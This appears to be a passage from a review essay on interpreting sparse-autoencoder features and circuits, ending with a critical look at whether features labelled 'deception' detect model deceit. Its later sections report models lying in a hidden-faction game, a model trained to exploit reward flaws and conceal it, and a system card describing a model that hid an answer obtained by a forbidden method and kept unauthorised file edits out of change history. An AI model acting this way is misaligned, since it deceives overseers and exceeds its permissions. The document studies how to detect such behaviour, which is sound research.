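Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the whole component of $a$ along $c$. The method then averages the results over many pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and selects the label whose vector best matches the average.

One feature was active mostly on images of spiders in webs, and methods without contrastive examples labelled it as a kind of spider. The contrasting images showed spiders and insects but no webs, so subtracting what they had in common with the activating images left "spider web". This was probably the better label, because one of the strongest activating images showed a web without a spider.

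To test the chosen labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each label and measured how strongly they activated the feature. Because this test starts from the label instead of the activations, it can reveal images that fit the label but don't activate the feature. For one kind of SAE, the average response was 57% of the feature's maximum, compared with 50% without the subtraction. Across all the models and label lists, the average improvement over three earlier methods was between 6% and 14%.

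The subtraction can also remove too much. One feature was active on elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. With $\gamma = 1$, the method removed most of what elephants share with other animals and chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant". On images of skin lesions, where the two sets of images were very similar, the method did worse than an older one unless $\gamma$ was lowered to 0.5. Contrastive examples may help with text for the same reason they help with images, but these experiments don't show by how much.

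### Checking a label by hand

Researchers can also treat a label as a hypothesis and look for passages that would refute it. Kim and colleagues note that in some newer systems a language model tests and revises its own labels, but that a language model still makes the final judgement. Their tool leaves that judgement to a person. It uses 20 activating examples for each feature, five from each quarter of the range from weak to strong activation, and labels from three language models.

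The experts sorted features into five groups, including well-explained features, features whose labels missed a pattern, and features with no coherent pattern. Kim and colleagues scored these decisions against a more careful set of judgements on 233 features, using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts each group equally, whatever its size.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed cut-offs on scores and similarity | 0.36 |
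| Features that an expert inspected | 0.60–0.65 |
| Features that a classifier sorted by imitating the expert | 0.23–0.29 |

The fixed cut-offs classified 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well-explained. A person inspecting the features caught many of these, but most of the benefit disappeared when a classifier extended the experts' judgements to features they hadn't seen. One of the study's authors made the reference judgements with help from a language model, so the figures measure agreement with a careful reader rather than with an independent standard.

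An inspection took about a minute. At that rate, one person would need more than 270 hours to inspect all 16,384 features, so an auditor may have to inspect only the few her conclusions depend on. Twenty examples also can't answer every question. One expert wanted to enter new text and see whether a feature became active, which is the most direct way to test a label already in doubt.

### Features that depend on an absence

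Activating examples are especially poor evidence when a feature is active partly because something is missing. One of Kim and colleagues' experts found that a feature the labels linked with the word "missing" was active on phrases such as "citation omitted". This feature is fairly easy to label because words about absence appear in the text. It is much harder to see from examples that feature 13143 depends on the absence of "state", because nothing in "station" or "Stanford" indicates this.

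Contrastive examples can help decide between rival labels, but only if the explainer model is asked the right question. Bouanani and colleagues ask it what is present in the activating images and absent from the others. For one feature, the activating images showed women and the contrasting images mostly showed men, and the resulting labels were about women. "A woman and no man" would fit both sets just as well, but an explainer that has to name something present is unlikely to suggest it. Testing the feature on a picture of a woman and a man together would distinguish between the two labels.

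The same check works for text. A researcher can take a passage on which the feature is active, add one thing at a time, and see whether any addition makes the feature inactive. She should also try additions that she expects to have no effect, since any change to a passage might lower the activation a little. For most SAE features, an absence alone is an unlikely label, because almost everything is absent from almost every passage, while a typical feature is active on very few. It is more likely that a feature is active only when one thing is present and another is absent.

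### Which rival labels survive every passage

Testing the layer 29 feature on "coffin" is enough to tell whether it responds to coffee or to the token "coff", without a theory of content. Tests can also settle whether a feature responds to spiders or webs, or to a woman or the absence of a man. When researchers disagree about labels like these, the sensible first assumption is that they haven't tested enough.

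Activations alone can't tell us whether a feature's failure to activate is an error, because that depends on what the feature is supposed to respond to. Suppose a feature is active on every English passage about diseases and on two-thirds of those in Cyrillic. We could label it "diseases" and say that it makes errors in Cyrillic. Or we could label it "diseases, described in a way that was common in training" and say that it makes no errors, because the passages it misses describe diseases in an uncommon way. Testing more passages would give a better estimate of the miss rate and might show a pattern. If the misses all involved rare spellings, the narrower label would become more plausible, but if they were scattered at random, the narrower label would amount to a list of exceptions.

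Other rival labels predict the same activations on every passage, so more text can't help decide between them. "Deception" and "a stage of an act of deception" are one such pair. In more ordinary pairs, the labels differ on what the feature does in the model. For example, "the text is about coffee" describes the passage, while "write about coffee" is more like an instruction, but a feature with either content could be active on exactly the same text.

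Activations can't separate these two labels because, for a given passage, the activations at one layer of a language model depend only on that layer and the ones before it. If someone replaced all the later layers, the feature would still be active on the same passages and to the same degree, even if the new layers didn't use it. So a complete record of a feature's activations, on every passage the model could take in, would leave out what the model does with the feature.

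## Whether interventions can decide between rival labels and circuits

An intervention on a feature shows how the rest of the model uses it. Two labels that fit the feature's activations on every passage may still predict different outputs when a researcher removes, replaces or amplifies the feature, so interventions can rule out labels that the activations can't. But they don't rule out every rival. In networks small enough for researchers to count the possible explanations, tens of thousands can pass the field's usual tests.

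### When steering separates two labels

The labels "the text is about coffee" and "write about coffee" could fit exactly the same activations of a feature. A researcher might give a chat model a passage about gardening, amplify the feature, and have the model continue the passage. If the continuation mentions coffee, the result fits both labels, because a model that treats the passage as being about coffee will probably write more about coffee.

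She then asks the model to name a drink that the passage doesn't mention. Suppose it answers "coffee" 30% of the time without steering. If the feature represents that the text is about coffee, amplifying it should lower this figure, because the model would treat coffee as a drink the passage mentions. If the feature works like an instruction to write about coffee, the figure should rise. The intervention is the same as before, but the labels now predict different outputs. The researcher has to keep the amplification moderate so that it doesn't force the word "coffee".

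Now suppose another feature is active just before a verb with a singular subject, and amplifying it makes "is" more likely than "are". It could represent "the subject is singular" or "the next verb should be singular". If the feature is in a middle layer, later layers may also use it to choose between "its" and "their" further on in the sentence. The researcher can amplify the feature, hold the verb fixed, and see whether the pronoun changes. If it does, the label about the subject is better supported.

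This test isn't available in the last layer, where only the step that turns activations into next-token probabilities uses the feature. Both labels predict the same change in the probabilities of "is" and "are" at every steering strength, so no intervention on the feature can distinguish between them.

### When two ways of removing neurons disagree

A researcher who removes part of a network has to replace its activations with something. Zero ablation sets them to zero, while resampling uses the values that the same neurons take on a different input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports a case where the two methods give conflicting results.

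The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz picked 12 neurons with large effects and measured the model's margin, which is the right option's score minus the wrong option's. Zero-ablating the 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zero-ablating 12 random neurons left it almost unchanged. The effect also held for reworded questions and for ten new ones. From these results, someone could easily have labelled the group "the correct answer".

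Resampling counts against that label. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely moved, even when the other question had a different correct option. The neurons take nearly the same values on every question. A neuron's value typically has a magnitude of 2.53 and differs by only 0.12 from its average on the other questions, so setting it to zero changes it about twenty times as much as swapping in a value from another question.

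Zero ablation shows that the model depends on these neurons, but resampling shows that it doesn't depend on how their activations vary between capital questions. A label such as "the correct answer" is a claim about that variation, so resampling is the relevant test. The neurons might still help the model distinguish capital questions from other kinds, and testing that would require swapping in activations from those other kinds.

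### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use the term "computational abstraction" for a circuit together with a mapping from the activations of its neurons to the variables of a simpler algorithm. They borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics and define two notions:

- Identifiability: an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.
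- Incompatibility: two explanations are incompatible if they have the same explanatory goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different computational abstractions. They may describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

The second definition excludes the differences of purpose that explanatory pluralism allows.

Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively. An even smaller invented network shows how one computation can have several explanations. It has inputs $a$ and $b$ and three hidden neurons, two of which are copies of each other:

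$$p = a + b, \qquad q = a + b, \qquad r = \max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

Its output is $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}q - 2r$, and it answers 1 if the output is above ¼.

| Inputs | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We can remove either $p$ or $q$, but not both, and still get every answer correct. So if we only remove whole neurons, three circuits compute XOR perfectly.

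Next we interpret each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a threshold above which it counts as 1. With a threshold between 0 and 1, $p$ is an OR gate, and with a threshold between 1 and 2 it is an AND gate. The same goes for $q$, while $r$ can only be AND. The gates must also account for the network's outputs, so $p$ and $q$ can't both be AND. If they were, all three gates would be 0 for the inputs 0, 0 and for the inputs 0, 1, but the network's outputs for these inputs differ. That leaves three interpretations of the full circuit. Each of the two smaller circuits has one interpretation, with its remaining copy as OR, so this network has five explanations.

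Méloux and colleagues ran the same kind of search on their trained network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. That makes 45,543 explanations, even though they didn't consider gates spread over several neurons.

They also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "OR, but not AND". To test whether $r$ corresponds to AND in the invented network, we run the network on 1, 1 and replace $r$ with its value from a run on 0, 1. In the algorithm, AND changes from 1 to 0 while OR stays at 1, so the answer should become 1. In the network, the output rises from 0 to 2, so the answer also becomes 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

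Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms against every set of neurons in their network. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm, after excluding those that were only trimmed versions of a larger one. So even a perfect score on this test didn't show which of the two algorithms the network used, or where.

When they repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of explanations rose with layer size, from 38 to 910,000 when they started with the circuit and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with the algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The numbers fell as networks had to compute more logic gates at once, but did not keep falling beyond four gates.

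These totals overstate how much the explanations differ in ways that matter to researchers. In the invented network, two of the three circuits differ only in which copy they keep, yet they are still incompatible under the definition. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. For those who do need one, they consider choosing the circuit with the fewest parts, but in their experiments this criterion didn't narrow the options to a single circuit. They would prefer stricter tests, including a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out.

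### Whether the problem persists in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. A standard algorithm then removed the connections that mattered least. Three extractions for each condition and model gave 75 circuits.

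The circuits for different token-frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. Interventions nevertheless suggested that the models copy rare and common words by a similar mechanism, which comparing the diagrams alone would not have shown. Connections found only for one band also helped with the others, and swapping internal states between bands worked. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions within one band gave different circuits that did the same job.

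If tests don't find different mechanisms, they may be unable to detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and their tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could have missed very small effects, and the researchers didn't look for differences between features inside a component.

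Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts would describe a model in the same way if they had to document it under the EU's AI Act. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Mahale varied the extraction method, the replacement for removed parts, the performance measure and several other choices, using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's rule for inclusion. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

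Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late ones. Part of the disagreement was about size, but even for circuits of equal size, the layers named in the statement differed 27% of the time. The choice of what replaces the removed parts and the source of the replacement values together explained 79% of the variation in circuit size. So the difference between zero ablation and resampling can affect which circuit a researcher finds in the first place.

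Mahale also tested whether these circuits were interchangeable, and concluded that they weren't. The median pair shared 4% of its connections. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but this is about what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for such coincidences:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two circuits are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of examples, and kappa is zero. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

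The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input tokens and repeated the extraction, while Mahale also changed the method. In Mahale's data, holding the prompt sample fixed reduced disagreement between statements by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prompts weren't the main source of the disagreement. Both results could be right if one method keeps finding interchangeable circuits and different methods find different circuits.

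Many of Mahale's circuits also barely perform the task. About a third contain only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small are right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing between the two names. Two such circuits failing on different examples doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms for the task. The largest circuits are right 95% of the time and agree on 92% of examples, but their kappa is still close to zero because they make their rare errors on different examples. A researcher could treat these larger circuits as equivalent when studying how the model usually finds the name, but not when investigating a rare failure.

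Neither study settles the question for larger models, and the two used different models and tasks. Mahale has planned a repeat on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, which would make the studies easier to compare.

### How many neurons a demonstration needs

Published demonstrations often show one group of neurons that changes a model's answer. The interpretability company Goodfire gave a 32-billion-parameter model a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the main character. Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group is necessary. Goodfire's model didn't fit in the available memory, so Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

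Yavuz gave the models similar two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from the first half of the question alone, "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of random neurons never did. The smallest sufficient subset had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed the pattern only after looking at some of the data.

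Replacing a group's values with those from a different two-step question also lowered the margin considerably, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying the intermediate one. This makes it uncertain whether the *Lion King* group should be labelled "Simba", and Yavuz doesn't claim that the groups encode only the intermediate answer.

### Mappings that fit any network

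So far, each variable of an algorithm has corresponded to particular neurons. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers first use a function called an alignment map to re-describe a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, translate the result back into activations, and let the model continue. They can train the alignment map to make the network behave like the chosen algorithm.

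Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
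4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a map can recover the network's input from its activations, compute the value of the algorithm's variable for that input, and store it in one of the new coordinates. The third assumption guarantees that, after a swap, some activations produce the answer the algorithm requires, and the map can be defined to yield those activations. The match is perfect, but the map itself performs the algorithm's computation.

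Sutter and colleagues found that learned maps achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy on a name-completion task like Mahale's in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The maps failed on names outside their training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names they were trained on.

### Restrictions on the mapping

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, as we would want from a test of what a network has learned. But some networks seem to encode information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the name task, but admit that they can't formally justify this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations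 Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a limit on how much a linear map can stretch a vector, which should make it harder to amplify a weak signal until it looks like a variable.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a model of English that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. Nothing in the model uses this neuron. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron with that direction so that the subject's gender appears to control the verb.

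Some invented numbers show how. Let $g$ be the value of the extra neuron, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let $n$ be the position along the verb direction, where the model says "is" if $n$ is negative and "are" if it is positive. Both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" have $n = -0.5$, so the model says "is" after either. The map now treats the diagonal between the two directions, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, as a single feature. To copy this feature from the "woman" sentence $s$ into the "man" sentence $m$, we compute

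$$m + \big((s - m)\cdot u\big)\,u = (-1,\ -0.5) + (1,\ 1) = (0,\ 0.5)$$

Now $n$ is positive, so the model outputs "are". Copying in the opposite direction gives $n = -1.5$ and leaves the verb as "is". The model appears to make verbs plural after feminine subjects, though it never does so in normal use.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, because it uses one direction to tell inputs apart and an unrelated one to change the output. They report that a standard search method, restricted to linear maps, found such features in existing models on subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition. In the example, changing each direction separately would expose the mistake, because the verb stays the same when we change $g$ alone.

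Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the 2025 theorem with older philosophical arguments that nearly any physical system carries out any computation if computation is defined loosely enough. They are willing to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map, since the map gives a researcher control over the network. But they argue that not every such claim explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training.

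Their example is a child who judges whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and then whether those two answers match. If the child really compares the results of two same-or-different judgements, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If a map has only memorised the original pictures, there is no reason to expect this. The test would catch the maps that failed on new names, but it might not catch a parasite feature. If the extra neuron also records the gender of "king" and "queen", copying the diagonal feature between sentences about them will change the verb too.

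### Non-unique circuits and indeterminate content

A circuit is not unique if more than one set of a network's parts can perform the task. This problem can arise without content indeterminacy, in which the facts do not settle what those parts represent, and vice versa.

In the invented XOR network, we can remove $p$ or $q$, so the circuit isn't unique. But $p$ and $q$ respond to the same inputs and affect the output in the same way, so whatever one of them represents, the other presumably represents too. By contrast, suppose the last-layer feature for singular verbs is the only part of its model that affects the choice between "is" and "are". The circuit would be unique at that layer, but interventions still wouldn't show whether the feature represents "the subject is singular" or "the next verb should be singular".

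Méloux and colleagues' interpretations bear more directly on content than their count of circuits does, because the interpretations concern what each neuron computes. But several consistent interpretations needn't mean that content is indeterminate. In the invented network, the full circuit allows $q$ to be OR or AND as long as $p$ is OR. But raising $q$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by ½, and so does raising it from 1 to 2. The network uses $q$ as a count, so "the number of inputs that are 1" is a better label than either gate. The rival interpretations remained because the search considered only logic gates.

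If a state's content depends on its causal role, as Geiger and colleagues think it often does, unrestricted maps could make content indeterminate as well. A state could play a role in every algorithm that can be mapped onto the network, and have a different content in each. Restricting the maps would remove many of these contents but wouldn't settle what the inputs represent. Geiger and colleagues take the contents of a system's inputs and outputs as given, and derive the contents of the states in between from their roles. If an input could represent either words of deceit or someone deceiving, the content of a state that compares two such inputs is uncertain in the same way, even if everyone agrees on the circuit.

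The two problems also have different practical consequences. A researcher who wants to stop a behaviour by removing a circuit needs to know whether another circuit could still produce it, even if both have the same content. If only one circuit produces the behaviour, removing that circuit can stop it even when the circuit's content is unsettled.

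## Whether the claim "this feature represents deception" survives

Safety researchers are especially interested in features whose labels mention deceit, because these might reveal that a model is misleading its users. The best-known early examples come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. A feature they labelled "treacherous turns" was active on complaints about companies that win users with a free service and add adverts once they dominate the market. When they held a feature labelled "secrecy or discreetness" at five times its highest recorded value, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user.

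Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from this. They weren't surprised that such features exist, since the varied text a model is trained on includes many stories of people betraying one another. They also noted that a model can contain information about lying, or be able to lie, without actually lying. "This feature represents deception" could therefore mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence.

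| Reading | What the claim means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The feature is active on text about deceit | Passages with and without deceit, chosen without looking at the feature |
| Concept | The model uses the feature wherever deceit matters to its task | Activity across many forms of deceit, and interventions that change the model's answers about deceit but not its other answers |
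| Signal | The feature is active when the model's own output is deceptive | Deceptive and honest outputs that match in wording and topic |
| Intention | The feature is part of an intention to deceive | Signs that the model has such an intention, and that changing the feature changes it |

The readings lower in the table are harder to establish, but some of them can be true even when a reading above them is false. For example, a feature might be active whenever the model misleads a user but inactive on a novel about con artists.

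### Deception, lying and attitudes

Williams and colleagues report the standard philosophical definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. Lying is stating something false that you don't believe. A footballer who feints deceives an opponent without lying, and someone who repeats an out-of-date train time says something false without lying or deceiving. Jokes, fiction and role play also contain false statements that aren't lies.

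These definitions are hard to apply to a model. In one test by Templeton and colleagues, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, which its architecture makes impossible. The claim was false, but Claude may have been mistaken about its own abilities or playing along. The researchers noticed that a feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they held that feature at twice its highest recorded value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. So a feature can affect whether an answer is truthful even though its label doesn't mention deceit.

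Researchers could avoid the problem by counting a model as deceptive whenever it regularly and predictably misleads users. Williams and colleagues reply that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internals depends on a richer notion of deception, which takes into account the model's internal states as well as its effect on users.

Finding the concept of deceit inside a model doesn't show how the model uses it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point with the concepts of killing and humans, which could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To tell these apart, we need to know the whole proposition. We also need to know the system's attitude to it, because a system can believe a proposition, have it as a goal, or suppose it for the sake of argument. A model that warns someone about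 a scam email and a model that writes one may both represent that the email will fool its reader, but only the second has this as a goal.

Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about features for dangerous AI, which were active when people asked Claude about itself. Claude might use such a feature to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

### Evidence for the topic and the concept

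The published examples for these features come from the 20 passages that activate each one most. A label based on the strongest activations doesn't show how much other text activates the feature or how much deceit it misses. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but they chose those four because they were easy to interpret. They also found it difficult to measure how reliably a feature responds to everything its label covers.

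There is better evidence that their feature for software backdoors represents a concept. It was active on discussions of hidden ways into a program. It was also active on pictures of hidden cameras, which a label about particular words would not explain. Amplifying the feature made Claude write a backdoor into some code.

The secrecy experiment is weaker evidence that the feature represents a concept, because a feature held at five times its natural maximum may have effects it never has in ordinary use. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature for hatred even more strongly, Claude produced racist abuse, and they noted that this doesn't mean it would do so when running normally. The secrecy experiment also fits a rival label, "write like a character with something to hide". A well-chosen question could distinguish the two labels, as with "the text is about coffee" and "write about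 coffee". If moderate amplification makes the model more likely to answer that the speaker in an innocent passage is keeping a secret, the model is using the feature to classify other people as secretive as well as to write about secrecy.

The passages behind the labels also came from a collection with no conversations in the format Claude uses to answer users. These passages show people deceiving people, so we can't tell from them whether the same features become active when Claude itself deceives someone.

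### Inactive features during a lie

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions, and gave each model an invented record of the first rounds. The model is the hidden leader of one faction, and the other players demand to know its side. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. The game has a law against lying, but the next president can pardon anyone who breaks it. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

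The researchers then looked at public SAE features for Google's Gemma 2. Features with the automatic labels "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled as relating to secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, they turned up or down more than 100 features whose labels concerned deception, but the model went on lying about its faction. Turning down features for bananas in the same way did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

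This counts against the signal reading of the four inactive features. It counts less against the concept reading, since a model might use a feature to recognise other people's deceit without needing it to write "I am a Snail" (Snails are one faction in a version of the game). But the game record is full of hidden roles and accusations, so a feature for deception in general would probably have been active on some of it. The labels may be too broad. "Betrayal in stories" might fit the first feature better, and testing it on more passages would show whether it does.

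The secrecy feature's activity is equally hard to interpret. Because the game is about secret roles, the feature might be just as active when the model tells the truth. A researcher could test this by varying the model's role and its answer separately. The table shows how three imaginary features would respond.

| Model's role | Model's answer | Feature for hidden roles | Feature for being a Slug | Feature for a false answer |
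|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snail | "I am a Snail" | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Snail | "I am a Slug" | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Slug | "I am a Snail" | Active | Active | Active |
| Slug | "I am a Slug" | Active | Active | Inactive |

If we tested only the third row, where a Slug lies, all three features would look like signals of deception. Even the feature for a false answer might not signal deception, because a false answer isn't always deceptive. The researcher should also have the model say "I am a Snail" as a joke to someone who knows its role. A feature that signals deception should be inactive in that case.

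The failure of steering is weaker evidence than it might seem from the number of features. If several parts of the network can produce the lie, turning down one at a time may change nothing. DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran only 2 to 30 trials per model. They say this is too few for meaningful confidence intervals and call the findings preliminary. Because the record of the game was invented, a model may also have been continuing a story about a liar. Its answer would then be role play, which the standard definition of lying excludes.

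### Features that separate deceptive from honest answers

Researchers can also ignore the labels at first and look for features whose activity differs between deceptive and honest answers. An informal analysis did this with a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide doing so. It compared 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with one answer in each pair hiding the objective and the other admitting it. It reported that 43 of 65,536 features were significantly more active on the answers that hid the objective.

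This need not contradict DeLeeuw and colleagues, because the features have ordinary triggers. One was active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the user's question. Evasive answers contain a lot of both. When the original Llama model, without the special training, read the same answers, the feature for praise still showed half the difference. So part of the difference between the two groups comes from the wording of the answers, which any model could pick up. Another feature showed a difference only in the trained model, which makes it a better candidate for something the training added, although nobody had tested what it causes.

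One of the five features listed as passing would fail under the usual correction for multiple comparisons. With 65,536 comparisons, that correction requires a p-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 0.00000076, and the feature's p-value is about six times that.

DeLeeuw and colleagues found a similar separation in a second experiment, where a Llama model received tips about a company and could trade on them illegally. Features clearly distinguished the answers that made the trade from those that refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", and an answer that places an order contains more of both than a refusal. Insider trading is also illegal whether or not the trader hides it, so telling these answers apart is not the same as detecting deception.

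A detector built on such features can be useful for the kind of answer it was built from. But labelling the feature for praise "concealment" would be a mistake, because the feature would also activate when an honest answer began with a compliment.

### Whether one signal covers every kind of lie

If some feature were active whenever a model deceives, a detector trained on one kind of lie should also work on others. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this with Gemma 2 27B. They trained probes on 1,000 examples that included invented claims, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. One set of probes used the model's full activations as input, and the other used 131,072 SAE features from the same layer.

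The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the simplest probe's scores, first from the full activations and then from SAE features. The last column is for a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie. This probe read activations from after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

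| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

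The activations contain information that separates deceptive from honest answers of each kind, but little of what the probes learned carried over from one kind to another. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't encode deception in a uniform way. The result is reasonable evidence against a general signal in that layer, but it isn't conclusive, because the probes may have learned other differences in the training examples and missed such a signal.

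In the last row the probes did worse than guessing, and on another model the score fell to about 0.14. At that score, a probe ranks the honest answer above the lie 86% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways, though they accept that the gap between their training and test data probably contributed. A simpler possibility is that the probes learned to detect confident assertion, which would give the same result because an invented claim asserts more than a false denial of knowledge does.

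In this experiment, at least, gaps in the SAE's dictionary don't seem to be the main reason its features detected deception poorly. Probes that read the full activations, which include whatever the SAE left out, did about equally badly. Without that comparison, a missing deception feature would have been a plausible explanation, since Templeton and colleagues thought that even their largest dictionary was probably missing most of the features in the layer.

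### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026 developers were citing labelled features in their safety reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on cases where the model covered up wrongdoing. The newsletter kenhuangus describes some of them. In one, an early version came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a method it wasn't allowed to use, then tried to disguise the answer's accuracy. In another, it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the project's change history. Features that Anthropic associates with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning.

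*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, explains that Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic then found the features that mattered most by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would change the output. This is better evidence than activity alone because it concerns the features' effects in the episode itself and doesn't depend on extreme amplification.

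The behaviour alone shows that something was wrong in these cases, because the model visibly altered the change history. The features add evidence that the model was processing the situation as one involving concealment, which supports the concept reading. Investigators may also learn something from them that the written answer leaves out. According to TechRadar, an Anthropic researcher said that these signals didn't always show up in the model's responses. But a model that reasons about how to hide an edit produces a passage about concealment, so a feature for the topic would also be active.

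To establish the signal reading, Anthropic would need to know how often these features are active when nothing is wrong. Cover-ups were rare, occurring in fewer than 0.001% of interactions according to kenhuangus. Suppose that a million interactions include ten cover-ups, and that a feature is active in all ten and in 0.1% of the other interactions. It will then be active in about 1,010 interactions, of which only 1% are cover-ups, so its activity would be poor evidence that the model had concealed anything. The feature could still be very useful, since people can read 1,010 transcripts more easily than a million.

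Anthropic could have collected such rates. *Section 4b*, another summary of the card, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from training and checked them for features related to deception, among other things. To estimate how many cover-ups the features miss, someone would also have to read transcripts in which those features were inactive.

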